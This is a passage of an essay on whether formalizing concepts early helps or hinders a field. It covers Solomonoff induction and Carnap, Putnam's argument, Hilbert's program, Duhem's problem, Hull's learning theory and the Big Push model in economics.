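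A more general bound covers sequences that involve chance, such as tosses of a biased coin. Let P be any computable probability distribution that generates the digits. There is a constant C, the same for every string x, such that M(x) ≥ C × P(x). In the 1978 paper summarized in Solomonoff, *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he gives a bound on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. Their expected total is at most

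−½ ln C

If the shortest program for P has K bits, C is about 2^(−K), and the bound is about 0.35K. For a 100-bit program, the total error over infinitely many predictions is at most about 35, so the errors must shrink toward zero. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The predictions approach certainty on the even-numbered digits and a probability of 1/2 on the others.

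The formula also deals with the problem of laws. If every individual is F, the sequence is 1111..., which a short program can print. The law's starting probability therefore does not shrink toward zero as the number of individuals grows. Li concludes that Solomonoff's approach can confirm "all ravens are black" in any computable world where it is true.

### What the formula gave up

No program can compute these predictions exactly. This follows from Putnam's argument and the limit on errors. If the predictions were computable, we could use them to build a sequence on which the method goes wrong at every step, and some program of finite length K would generate that sequence. But by the limit on errors, the method could go wrong on it at most K times, which is a contradiction.

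M(x) is hard to calculate in practice because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and we have no general way to identify them. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−|p|) whenever one prints x. The total rises toward M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) it still is.

Solomonoff's early papers were not fully rigorous. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the mathematics that researchers now use. Levin replaced the computable distributions with a larger class, whose values a computer need only approximate from below, as in the running total. This class contains M, which is at least a constant multiple of every other member. The class of computable distributions has no such member, by Putnam's argument.

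In Levin's version, M is not strictly a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff disliked this and preferred to rescale the numbers. According to Gács and Vitányi, he had a long technical argument with Levin and Robert Solovay about it.

The probabilities also depend on which universal computer we choose. Solomonoff proved that switching computers changes them by at most a constant factor, because any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed program. But that factor can be as large as we like if someone picks the computer after seeing the data. This brings back Goodman's problem about "grue". A computer with "grue" among its basic operations would have a shorter program for grue emeralds than for green ones, and the theory has no rule that excludes such a computer.

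### What Solomonoff took from Carnap

In his undated *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff calls his approach "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap". He kept Carnap's picture of a possible universe as a long string of symbols, with a function that gives each string a probability. He also kept Carnap's method of predicting by comparing the probabilities of different continuations, and the view that science does not strictly need laws. But he changed the function, because Carnap's first one could deal only with the kind of regularity found in tosses of a biased coin, and Solomonoff wanted one that could deal with any regularity someone could describe.

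In an autobiographical paper of 1997, which Sterkenburg quotes at length, Solomonoff recalls thinking that Carnap's starting probabilities depended too heavily on the language, and that the richer the language became, the less the predictions depended on the data. He reports that Carnap admitted both difficulties. Solomonoff could keep most of the framework and look to replace one part because he had an exact formula to work from.

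The early papers support his account. The 1960 report cites only Carnap's 1950 book. The 1964 paper states its problem in Carnap's notation and, using Carnap's term, says that Turing machines serve to "explicate" simplicity. The influence ran almost entirely from Carnap to Solomonoff. In March 1951 Carnap wrote four pages of notes headed "R.J. Solomonoff", about a probability function based on information theory, but Sterkenburg found no evidence that Carnap ever read Solomonoff's later work.

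Carnap supplied the problem and the framework, but much of the solution came from elsewhere. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, reports that her husband was looking for a general method of scientific discovery by the age of about 16, before he met Carnap. He took the idea that the amount of information in a message depends on its probability from the information theorist Claude Shannon. He hoped to work in the other direction, finding how far some data could be compressed and calculating its probability from that. But any data can be compressed into a single bit with a suitable convention, so he needed to fix the convention in advance. Turing machines, which he learned to appreciate through Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy in the 1950s, provided one. Noam Chomsky's work on formal grammars also helped.

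### Whether Carnap was needed

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose probability axioms appear above as a success of formalization, reached program length by a different route, while trying to define randomness. Richard von Mises had earlier tried to base probability on infinite random sequences, in which each outcome has a stable long-run frequency and no gambler can find a winning system. Von Mises did not specify exactly which systems to consider. Alonzo Church proposed the computable ones in 1940, but Jean Ville had already shown that von Mises's notion of a system was too narrow to cover all feasible betting strategies. By then most mathematicians had abandoned von Mises's program in favor of Kolmogorov's axioms.

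Kolmogorov still thought that applying the axioms to the world required some notion of frequency. In 1963 he saw how to define randomness for finite sequences. Roughly, a sequence is random if no simple rule selects a subset of its digits with noticeably different frequencies. He then needed a measure of how simple a rule is, and in 1965 he proposed the length of the shortest program. He later said he had reached this idea before he knew of Solomonoff's work. Gregory Chaitin, whom Gács and Vitányi call a third inventor, also worked on defining randomness.

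So mathematicians would have had program-length complexity without Carnap. His influence matters more for the use of that complexity in prediction, where Gács and Vitányi give Solomonoff priority by several years. But Levin arrived at the same function M while studying complexity and randomness, not in response to Solomonoff, and in 1975 Howard independently described prediction with a weighted average of all computable distributions. Judging by these dates, I think Carnap brought the theory forward by ten or fifteen years, perhaps less.

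Even that head start had a limited effect, since few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's publications until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968. They later had at least one important consequence, the principle of minimum description length, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen traced to Solomonoff's work. Under this principle, statisticians choose the model that allows the shortest description of the data.

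However, Kolmogorov's independent discovery doesn't support waiting to formalize, because he too started from a formal definition with known faults, von Mises's definition of randomness. Neither he nor Solomonoff arrived at program length by informally discussing what "simple" or "random" means.

However, Carnap's program took up most of his last three decades. Putnam said he should abandon it, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos suspected that it was degenerating. A small group of followers carried on, and mathematical logicians still develop the technical side. But few researchers outside that group were tied to his formalism. Bayesians such as Jeffrey, who let people start from any consistent set of probabilities, could do without Carnap's formulas.

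### Whether Solomonoff escaped Putnam's argument

Marcus Hutter, a leading researcher on algorithmic probability, called it a universal solution to the induction problem. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, says more cautiously that Solomonoff's results "partially resolve" the problem of where starting probabilities should come from, and adds that nobody can compute the universal distribution.

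Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that the conflict Putnam found remains. Levin's larger class avoids the diagonal argument for M itself, but a prediction is a ratio of two values of M. As we run programs for longer, our estimates of both values rise, so the estimate of their ratio can rise or fall.

A version of Putnam's argument shows that we cannot even approximate the predictions from below. Suppose we could. We write 1s until the rising estimate of the method's probability for another 1 passes 1/2, then write a 0, and keep repeating this. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the method would go wrong on it infinitely often, which the limit on errors rules out. Sterkenburg adds that weakening the demand for computability further does not help, because a diagonal argument reappears at every level.

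Anyone who uses the method therefore has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. The rule for deciding has to be computable, because nobody can follow one that isn't. The result is then an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable pattern.

Supporters often answer that the theory is an ideal for practical methods to approach. Sterkenburg objects that for any computable predictor, however bad, we can choose a universal computer and a time limit that make the predictor count as an approximation to the ideal. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone justifies a choice of computer. This objection is strong, and the guarantee that makes the ideal attractive holds only for the full, uncomputable version, so no practical method has it.

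A similar limit applies to inductive logics for richer languages. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic, as a language for science presumably must. One established approach gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If we require only that *provable* sentences get a probability of 1, a computer can approximate suitable probabilities in the limit but cannot compute them. We never know how close the approximation is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless for finite reasoners. In logical induction, a method from AI alignment research, a program instead keeps revising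 its probabilities as it calculates.

Solomonoff's method also conflicts with Nicod's criterion, under which a black raven always supports "all ravens are black". Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that seeing a black raven sometimes lowers the probability of this law under Solomonoff's method. This can happen because the observation eliminates programs that agree with the law but predicted a different object at that point, such as a white shoe. If those programs had enough weight, the law loses more support than its rivals do. Leike and Hutter blamed Nicod's criterion rather than Solomonoff's method, which is reasonable because Good's example of the crows had already counted against the criterion.

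### Uses in machine learning

Researchers now use algorithmic probability to explain why neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. Mingard and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Sterkenburg discusses, set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, and the frequencies roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity as estimated by a standard compression algorithm. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's theory and suggested exploring it further. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant but doubts that the theory adds much to it. A network's bias toward one kind of simplicity suits some data and not other data, and researchers have to find out which data it suits.

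Other researchers use the theory to train networks. In a 2025 paper on "universal pre-training", Peter Bloem generated artificial data by random computation, much as Solomonoff imagined feeding a computer random bits, and trained models on it before using any real data. The models could then make useful predictions on various real datasets without further training, and larger models did better. When Bloem trained them further on real data, they learned faster and generalized better than models that started from scratch. The proofs about M do not guarantee these results, since the models are computable, but the idea for the experiment came from the theory.

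## The argument that a wrong formalization can help

Supporters of early formalization often generalize from histories like those of Ayer and Carnap. Ayer's criterion and Carnap's formulas both failed, but critics could prove exactly how they failed, and other people could build on the result. The general argument has four premises:

1. We can refute an exact claim where we could not refute a vague one.
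2. The failure points to a particular assumption.
3. Researchers act on the failure.
4. Without the attempt, they would have learned the same lesson later or not at all.

If one of these is false in a given case, the wrong formalization may still have helped, but not in the way the argument describes.

### Exact claims that no experiment can refute

Exact claims are usually easier to refute. Church could prove that Ayer's criterion excludes almost nothing because Ayer had stated it exactly. The slogan that science should rest on experience is too vague for such a proof.

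The French physicist Pierre Duhem described an exception from chemistry in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. The law of multiple proportions states that when elements form more than one compound, their masses in the second are whole-number multiples of their masses in the first. For example, 3 grams of carbon combine with 4 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 8 grams in carbon dioxide, so the multiples are 1 for carbon and 2 for oxygen. If a chemist had found 8.548 grams instead of 8, the law would still hold, with multiples of 1,000 and 2,137. Every measurement has some margin of error, so some set of whole numbers always fits. Experiments therefore could not count against the exact law, but they could count against the vaguer claim chemists used in practice, that the whole numbers are *small*.

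People adopt premature formalizations before they can reliably tell whether these capture the concept. This may also be a reason to doubt that the first premise applies to them, but only where people cannot agree on any clear counterexample, as with Hempel's green leaf, because one clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

### Which assumption to blame

Duhem is better known for an objection to the second premise. Physicists never derive a prediction O from a single hypothesis H. They also need other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about their instruments, for example:

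If H and A₁ and ... and Aₙ, then O.

If O does not happen, we can conclude only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was more like a doctor, who has to guess the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

A guess about which assumption is at fault can be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, so they again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, Vulcan did not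 exist, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

Duhem's point covers definitions as well as laws. In mechanics, "free fall" means motion with constant acceleration. Suppose a sensitive instrument shows slight variations in the acceleration of a stone that anyone would say was falling freely. We can conclude that the definition is wrong, or we can keep it and say that the stone was not quite in free fall because the air slowed it down. Physicists keep the definition, since rejecting it would mean rebuilding mechanics. Duhem thought this sensible but not logically necessary. Anyone defending a formalization of belief or agency can likewise say that a troublesome example was not really a case of belief or agency.

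Some philosophers go further and conclude that evidence never gives us good grounds to reject a particular hypothesis. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's argument does not even imply that we can always save a hypothesis by changing something else.

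The objection is weaker when a proof, rather than an experiment, shows that a formalization fails. Church's proof used only Ayer's definition, ordinary logic and three unrelated observation sentences, so little besides the definition could be at fault. But a proof may still leave researchers to choose what to give up. Putnam's proof did not show which of his two demands to drop, and Carnap and Solomonoff dropped different ones. The second premise is therefore too strong. A formal failure gives researchers a short list of possible faults, which is still more than they usually get from a vague idea.

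Scientists may also be slow to act on evidence that a formalization is wrong. For thousands of years, Duhem wrote, people were certain that light travels in straight lines, and surveyors and carpenters practically defined a straight line that way. In the seventeenth century Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading slightly at the edges of shadows. Physicists long attributed such effects to some source of error, and optics advanced remarkably once they stopped. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another, and gave up only after Léon Foucault found in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Duhem thought that only "good sense" tells scientists when to stop repairing a theory, and that vanity often delays the decision.

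### Hilbert's program

David Hilbert's program for the foundations of mathematics is probably the best case for the argument. Around 1900, mathematicians had found contradictions in the theory of infinite sets, and some wanted to abandon much of the mathematics that relied on it. Hilbert hoped to show that this was unnecessary. In 1921 he proposed that mathematicians express all of classical mathematics in axiom systems and then prove that these systems were consistent, meaning that they never led to a contradiction (Zach, 2005, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). The consistency proofs had to be "finitary", which roughly meant that they dealt only with finite objects such as strings of symbols. This seemed possible because even a proof about infinite sets is a finite string of symbols.

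Hilbert's main technique was the epsilon substitution method. In a formal proof, a statement such as "some number has property A" refers to the infinite collection of all numbers. Hilbert replaced it with a statement about one number, "the chosen number has property A". We start by choosing 0 for every such number. If this makes a step of the proof false, because some other number has the property and 0 doesn't, we change the choice and check again. If this process always ends, every proof turns into a list of true statements about particular numbers, so no proof can end in 0 = 1. A consistency proof must therefore show that the process always ends. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains that these consistency proofs let the infinite back in "through a back door".

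Kurt Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of real numbers, when he found his incompleteness theorems, published in 1931. The theorems apply to any consistent axiom system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Some statement of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted in such a system, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. Finitary reasoning seemed to be only a small part of what these systems can express, so it could hardly prove them consistent.

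Duhem's problem applies even here. Hilbert had never defined "finitary" exactly, and Gödel noted in 1931 that there might be finitary proofs that his system could not express. According to Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, Hilbert's school kept working on consistency proofs for decades, and Gödel published one for arithmetic in 1958, based on an extension of the finitary standpoint. Researchers did act on the failure, but many did so by relaxing Hilbert's conditions and continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* entry calls this later work central to proof theory.

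Hilbert also wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula of logic follows from the axioms. Producing one would prove that such a method exists, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "mechanical method". In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) defined it as a method that an idealized machine can carry out by reading and writing symbols on a tape. He proved that no such machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print the symbol 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine prints 0. A method for deciding all formulas would therefore also determine whether any given machine prints 0, which is impossible. Alonzo Church had proved the same result slightly earlier using a different definition. Their work founded computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate.

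How much credit Hilbert deserves depends partly on what Turing was trying to do. In *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair (2025) wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter called dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve Hilbert's problem, and Alex_Altair admitted to being unsure. The full title of Turing's paper supports dsj's account, since it ends "with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem", the German name for Hilbert's problem. The fourth premise therefore holds up well here. Without Hilbert's exact question, it is hard to see why anyone in 1936 would have needed an exact definition of "mechanical method".

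However, logicians still use the definition of a formal proof that Hilbert's program relied on. The error was in his prediction of what formal proofs could achieve. The case therefore shows the value of stating an aim precisely enough that it can be proved impossible. It is weaker evidence for adopting definitions that may distort a concept.

### Notation as a check on intuition

A separate argument for formalization doesn't depend on failure at all. Gottlob Frege introduced his logical notation in 1879 partly to stop "anything intuitive" from entering a proof unnoticed. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *Notations in logic*, treats this as a psychological claim and looks for evidence. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether various short arguments were logically valid, and recorded how often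 they said yes:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Unfamiliar words seem to reduce this bias. In a 1999 study, Walter Sá and colleagues gave people the argument "All living things need water. Roses need water. Roses are living things." Only 32% recognized it as invalid. The same people then read about an imaginary planet and judged an argument of the same form about "wampets" and animals of the "hudon" class. This time 78% got it right. Dutilh Novaes suggests that symbols work in the same way, because they do not immediately bring our beliefs to mind and because the rules of a notation limit which steps we can take. This is plausible, but the participants read made-up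 words, not formulas, and Dutilh Novaes says researchers had not yet sufficiently studied whether notation itself reduces bias.

Geometry provides a good example of the benefit. For about two thousand years, it seemed obvious that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry with more than one. It looked absurd, but its theorems followed from its axioms, and mathematicians later proved it as consistent as Euclid's.

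Sometimes, though, the intuition is right and the formalism is wrong. Carnap's simplest rule was consistent, and he could reject it only because he had kept an informal idea of what learning from experience is. Dutilh Novaes grants that people rely on prior beliefs "for good reasons", and notes that Frege thought the intuitive steps mathematicians take are usually correct. In an interview in Glass Bead's *Formalisms Formalizations*, the historian Reviel Netz points out that mathematicians have almost always worked with theories whose meaning they understood, not with bare symbols.

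The experiments also asked participants to judge only whether a conclusion followed, so prior belief was irrelevant by design. Researchers judging whether a definition fits a concept, however, have little to go on except intuitions about examples. Notation helps them work out what a definition implies, but it doesn't help them judge whether the definition is a good one, and those who have learned to distrust intuition may even judge this worse.

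### When another field gets the benefit

In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that a vortex ring in a fluid without friction would last forever. (A smoke ring is a rough example, although air has friction.) In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, watched Peter Guthrie Tait make smoke rings bounce off each other, and proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists then thought filled all space. A ring could be knotted, and without friction the knot could never come undone. Each element might be a different knot, which would explain why atoms are permanent and come in a limited number of kinds. But Kelvin never proved that the rings were stable, and the theory had no good explanation of gravity. He had given it up by the end of the century.

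Tait, meanwhile, had begun to list the possible knots by the smallest number of crossings needed to draw them. With the help of Thomas Kirkman and Charles Little, he had reached ten crossings by 1885. These tables were among the first substantial work in knot theory, and mathematicians proved some of Tait's conjectures only a century later. Someone might well have started such tables without Kelvin, since Johann Listing had published a study of knots in 1847.

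In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a model of the brain as a network of simple switches. In the model, time passes in steps, and a neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired at the previous step and none of its inhibitory inputs did. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if it needs only one. The model was poor biology, because real neurons have no common clock and how often they fire matters.

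In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene asked which patterns of past input such a network could recognize. A network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ states, and its current state is its only record of past input. Two states are enough to track whether the number of pulses so far is even. But no such network can always determine whether two lines have carried the same number of pulses, because the difference can grow without limit. Kleene showed that the recognizable patterns are exactly those we can build from single inputs by allowing alternatives, putting one pattern after another, and repeating. Programmers still search text with "regular expressions" built this way, and computer scientists call the machines that recognize these patterns finite automata. Engineers designing switching circuits arrived at much the same machines within a few years, so the head start from the neural model was probably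 short.

Neither example fits the four-premise argument, because the benefit didn't depend on the model failing or on anyone finding the faulty assumption. It came from having an exact object that was interesting to study for its own sake. Tait could count knots whether or not atoms were knots, and Kleene's theorem holds for McCulloch and Pitts's networks whatever brains are like.

The benefit also went mainly to other fields. For human knowledge as a whole, a gain in mathematics is as good as a gain in physics, but knot tables were no use to a chemist in 1880 who wanted to know why elements combine as they do. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which did help, appeared two years after Kelvin's proposal and used no model of the atom. McCulloch and Pitts's model helped its own subject somewhat more, because it encouraged people to think of the brain as computing something and was also an ancestor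 of today's artificial neural networks. If the question is whether formalizing a concept helps the field that needs it, Kelvin's theory should count as a failure, though perhaps one that did the field little harm.

### The failures nobody remembers

These cases are all famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often formalization helps. Suppose a thousand people each formalize something, and ten of the results prove useful. Later generations remember only those ten and twenty notorious failures. A historian who studies the remembered cases will find that a third were useful, when the true figure is 1%.

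An anonymous commenter raised this objection in 2025 in reply to a post by Alex_Altair. The post defended agent foundations, which is alignment research that seeks mathematical definitions of agency, goals and reasoning. Alex_Altair could hardly think of experiments relevant to the work. The commenter wrote that "you only ever hear about the cool math stuff that becomes useful later on", and that most mathematics will never have a practical use. Computation, the defenders' favorite example, might be unusually easy to formalize.

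Another commenter, aysja, answered that people forget most experiments too, so the same objection would count against empirical research. A low success rate also doesn't show how much the successes are worth. In aysja's view, philosophical and mathematical thinking has produced a very large share of scientific progress, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity.

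The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that experiments are supposed to eliminate bad ideas and that a theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is inappropriate. The commenter added that the successes on aysja's list all depended on later experiments to correct them. That is true of much of the physics but not of Turing's proof, which needed no experiment. Alex_Altair replied that avoiding experiments did not mean avoiding all contact with reality, and described constantly checking whether assumptions were realistic. There was still no theory to test after more than three years of work.

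In arithmetic terms, a few large successes can outweigh many failures. If each attempt takes 1 unit of effort and a success is worth 500, a thousand attempts with ten successes take 1,000 units and return 5,000. But a success that others would have reached ten years later is worth only ten years' use of it, and the effort counted should include the time of everyone who adopts a bad formalization, not just its author's. Most of aysja's examples are ideas that turned out to be largely right, so they support thinking mathematically before the data are in but provide little evidence about formalizations that turn out to be wrong.

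Neither side had an unbiased sample, which would require choosing cases without knowing how they turned out. We might take every paper in certain journals in 1950 that proposed a formal definition of a previously informal concept, and follow each for fifty years. Readers who did not know the purpose of the study could judge whether each definition was right, sharpened a question by failing, caused lock-in, or was ignored. They would count gains to other fields separately, and compare the results with those of informal papers on the same problems. We could not start from the 1956 volume in which Kleene's paper appeared, because we would be choosing it for its success.

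Published papers would still leave out abandoned attempts. Alex_Altair remarked that even more work is abandoned before it produces a theorem than after. The choice of subjects would matter too. The anonymous commenter had quoted an older argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that simple mathematical models suit planets better than happiness or startups. Ngo then joined the discussion to say that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

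Even a good sample could easily miss rare, large successes. If one formalization in 500 produces something as valuable as computability theory, a random sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing none. We would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. A survey of realistic size could show what usually happens when people formalize a concept early, but probably not whether a few great successes make up for the rest.

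## Four cases in which a formal framework may have cost decades

Critics of early formalization also have famous cases. Like the famous successes, these can't show what usually happens, but they do show how the harm happens and how long it can last. In psychology, economics, psychiatry and computer security, people adopted exact frameworks that left out something important, and many kept using them for years after others had pointed out what was missing.

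### Hull's equations of learning

The American psychologist Clark Hull wanted to give his field laws like those of physics. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Clark Leonard Hull* (2024) quotes his reasons for choosing psychology. He wanted work that involved theory and automatic machinery, in a field so new that a young man could get noticed without waiting for his predecessors to die.

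In 1940 Hull and five colleagues published a theory of how people memorize lists, with its postulates written in symbolic logic. It won more admiration than readers. *Principles of Behavior* (1943) had far more influence. In this theory, each time a reward follows a response, a hidden quantity called habit strength grows by a fixed fraction of the distance left to its maximum. If the fraction is a tenth and the maximum is 100, habit strength after N rewards is

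H = 100 × (1 − 0.9^N)

This gives 10 after one reward, 19 after two and about 65 after ten. The tendency to respond, E, also depends on a drive such as hunger, D:

E = H × D

Hull multiplied habit strength by drive, so in his theory a well-trained rat that has just eaten hardly responds. He based this largely on two experiments in which rats had learned to press a bar for food. After the food stopped, the rats kept pressing longer if they had earned more rewards before, and longer still if they were hungry.

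Hull's theory left out what an animal knows or expects. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. When they put food at the end on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately did as well as others that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the maze without any reward, which Hull's equations did not allow.

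The usual measure of Hull's dominance comes from his student and ally Kenneth Spence. Spence found that about 40% of the experimental articles in two leading journals from 1941 to 1950 referred to Hull's work, as did about 70% of those on learning and motivation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L. (1884-1952)*. Citing Hull did not necessarily mean agreeing with him. Another entry, *Hull, Clark L*, notes that psychologists framed much of the period's research on learning in his terms whether they hoped to support the theory or to disprove it. It attributes his influence to a degree of rigor and detail that was then unfamiliar in psychology.

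In 1954, two years after Hull died, Sigmund Koch, once sympathetic to the theory, published a critique of it more than 150 pages long. Koch argued that Hull had never tied quantities such as habit strength firmly to anything observable, and that he had derived supposedly general laws, with exact constants, from a few special experiments on rats. Spence and his students carried on into the 1960s, but by then many psychologists had turned to smaller mathematical models of particular experiments, or to the study of memory and thought. Ernest Hilgard, looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* on a textbook that had featured Hull's papers, wrote that interest in them had declined but that enthusiastic disciples had kept it alive.

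Hull's defenders say that exactness made his equations easy to refute, and his treatment of reward is a good example. In his 1943 theory, the size of a reward affected behavior only by setting the maximum for habit strength, which changes slowly. But Leo Crespi had reported in 1942 that rats running for food changed speed within a few trials when the reward became larger or smaller. Hull responded by adding a separate term for incentive, which could change quickly. This is sharpening, because the failure showed which part of the equation to change. Tolman's informal alternative also had a weakness. He said that rats form something like a map of the maze, but he had no rule for getting from the map to behavior. His rival Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought".

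The defense is weaker for the theory as a whole. Hull's theory had sixteen postulates and many adjustable constants, so he could nearly always repair one part and keep the rest, as Duhem would have predicted. Tolman's experiment also came thirteen years before *Principles of Behavior*, so psychologists did not need the equations to discover the gap. Still, the rule that learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance survived. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built their influential 1972 model of conditioning on it, but they defined the distance as the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expects from all the signals present. At worst, Hull's framework seems to have delayed part of one field by ten or fifteen years.

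### Increasing returns in development economics

A formal framework can also do harm by excluding ideas that nobody knows how to state in it. Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes how this happened to a group of ideas about why poor countries stay poor.

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a large new shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money on its own, because its workers would spend only a little of their wages on shoes. But if many industries built factories at once, each factory's workers would buy the others' products, and all of them could be profitable. A country might therefore stay poor only because nobody wants to invest first, and a coordinated "Big Push" could help it escape. Albert Hirschman and others developed similar ideas over the next fifteen years.

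The argument depends on increasing returns to scale, meaning that a large factory makes goods more cheaply than a small one. Otherwise, someone could start with a small shoe factory and expand later. But increasing returns favor big firms, which can influence prices, and until about 1975 economists had a workable mathematical model of an economy only if no firm in it could do so. They had standard models of a single monopolist, but no general theory of a few large rivals, let alone of an economy full of them.

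As economists came to expect a formal model in every paper, they stopped discussing increasing returns. Krugman thinks nobody could have published a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's after 1970, and recalls that when he was a student in the 1970s, the older theory seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". One idea from the earlier period, Arthur Lewis's assumption that poor countries have surplus workers on farms, still inspired a large literature, although the evidence for it was weak. Lewis had left out economies of scale, so other economists could model his idea with the tools they had.

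Krugman compares this with the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps filled the interior with details from travelers' reports, including Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also people with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers accepted only what reliable observers with instruments had seen, so they removed real cities and rivers along with the imaginary people. By the eighteenth century the coastline was nearly perfect and the interior was almost empty. Explorers filled the gap by the end of the nineteenth century.

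The gap in economics closed in 1989, when Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model of the Big Push. A numerical example shows how Krugman's simplified version works. Suppose an economy makes many goods and has 100 workers for each. With traditional methods, each worker makes one unit, which sells for 1 and pays a wage of 1. A modern factory needs 40 workers just to operate, plus half a worker per unit, and must pay each worker 1.15 to attract them from traditional work. It can't charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut it.

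| | One modern factory | Modern factories for every good |
|---|---|---|
| Units each factory sells | 100 | 120 |
| Workers it needs | 90 | 100 |
| Wages it pays | 103.5 | 115 |
| Profit | −3.5 | 5 |

A factory built alone loses money, so nobody builds the first one. If all the factories open together, people earn more and buy more, and every factory makes a profit. This trap exists only for wages between about 1.11 and 1.20. Below that range a single factory is profitable, so the country industrializes without help, and above it even a Big Push fails. Krugman considers this an advantage of the model over the verbal argument, which had made the trap sound inevitable. Economists could now measure whether a country was likely to be in a trap.

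The price limit in this model avoids the unsolved problem of how large rivals set prices. The model takes three pages, two equations and a diagram, and Krugman suspects that someone could have written it in 1955. If someone had, the profession might have kept an important idea for the next 34 years.

Krugman nevertheless thinks that economists were basically right to insist on models. He points to the meteorologist Dave Fultz, who heated the rim of a rotating dishpan of water and produced currents that looked like the trade winds and the jet stream. The pan was unlike the Earth in most respects, but the experiment showed that temperature differences and rotation are enough to produce the basic pattern of the weather. Krugman thinks people who refuse to use simplified models end up relying on metaphors, without noticing that these are simplified models too. Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal rejected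 formal methods on principle, and their followers lost influence. The ideas returned only when other economists learned to model them.

This recovery went beyond development economics. In a lecture, Krugman describes how new models of competition among many slightly different products gave economists "gadgets" for handling increasing returns. In the late 1970s, economists used these to explain why similar countries trade. Krugman (1990) used them in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* to explain why manufacturing can concentrate in one region.

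Krugman has a stake in this story, since he became famous for such models. His claim that the crisis was methodological, and not empirical or ideological, is probably too strong. By 1970 economists were publishing detailed evidence that governments had wasted a lot of money protecting new industries, and this evidence would have damaged the Big Push in any case. But bad results don't explain why economists found the idea meaningless rather than false. Krugman also advises other modelers to look for good ideas among people who don't write models, then admits that he can't think of any. If the framework does hide such ideas from those who use it, we should expect him to say this whether or not the ideas exist.

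### Checklists for mental disorders

In 1959 Carl Hempel, whose theory of confirmation appears above, spoke to psychiatrists about classification. Two psychiatrists who saw the same patient often made different diagnoses, and Hempel recommended definitions with clear criteria that different observers could apply in the same way. He did not think clear criteria were enough. In an earlier book he had defined a person's "hage" as height in millimeters times age in years. Anyone can measure hage accurately, but it is useless because it appears in no scientific law.

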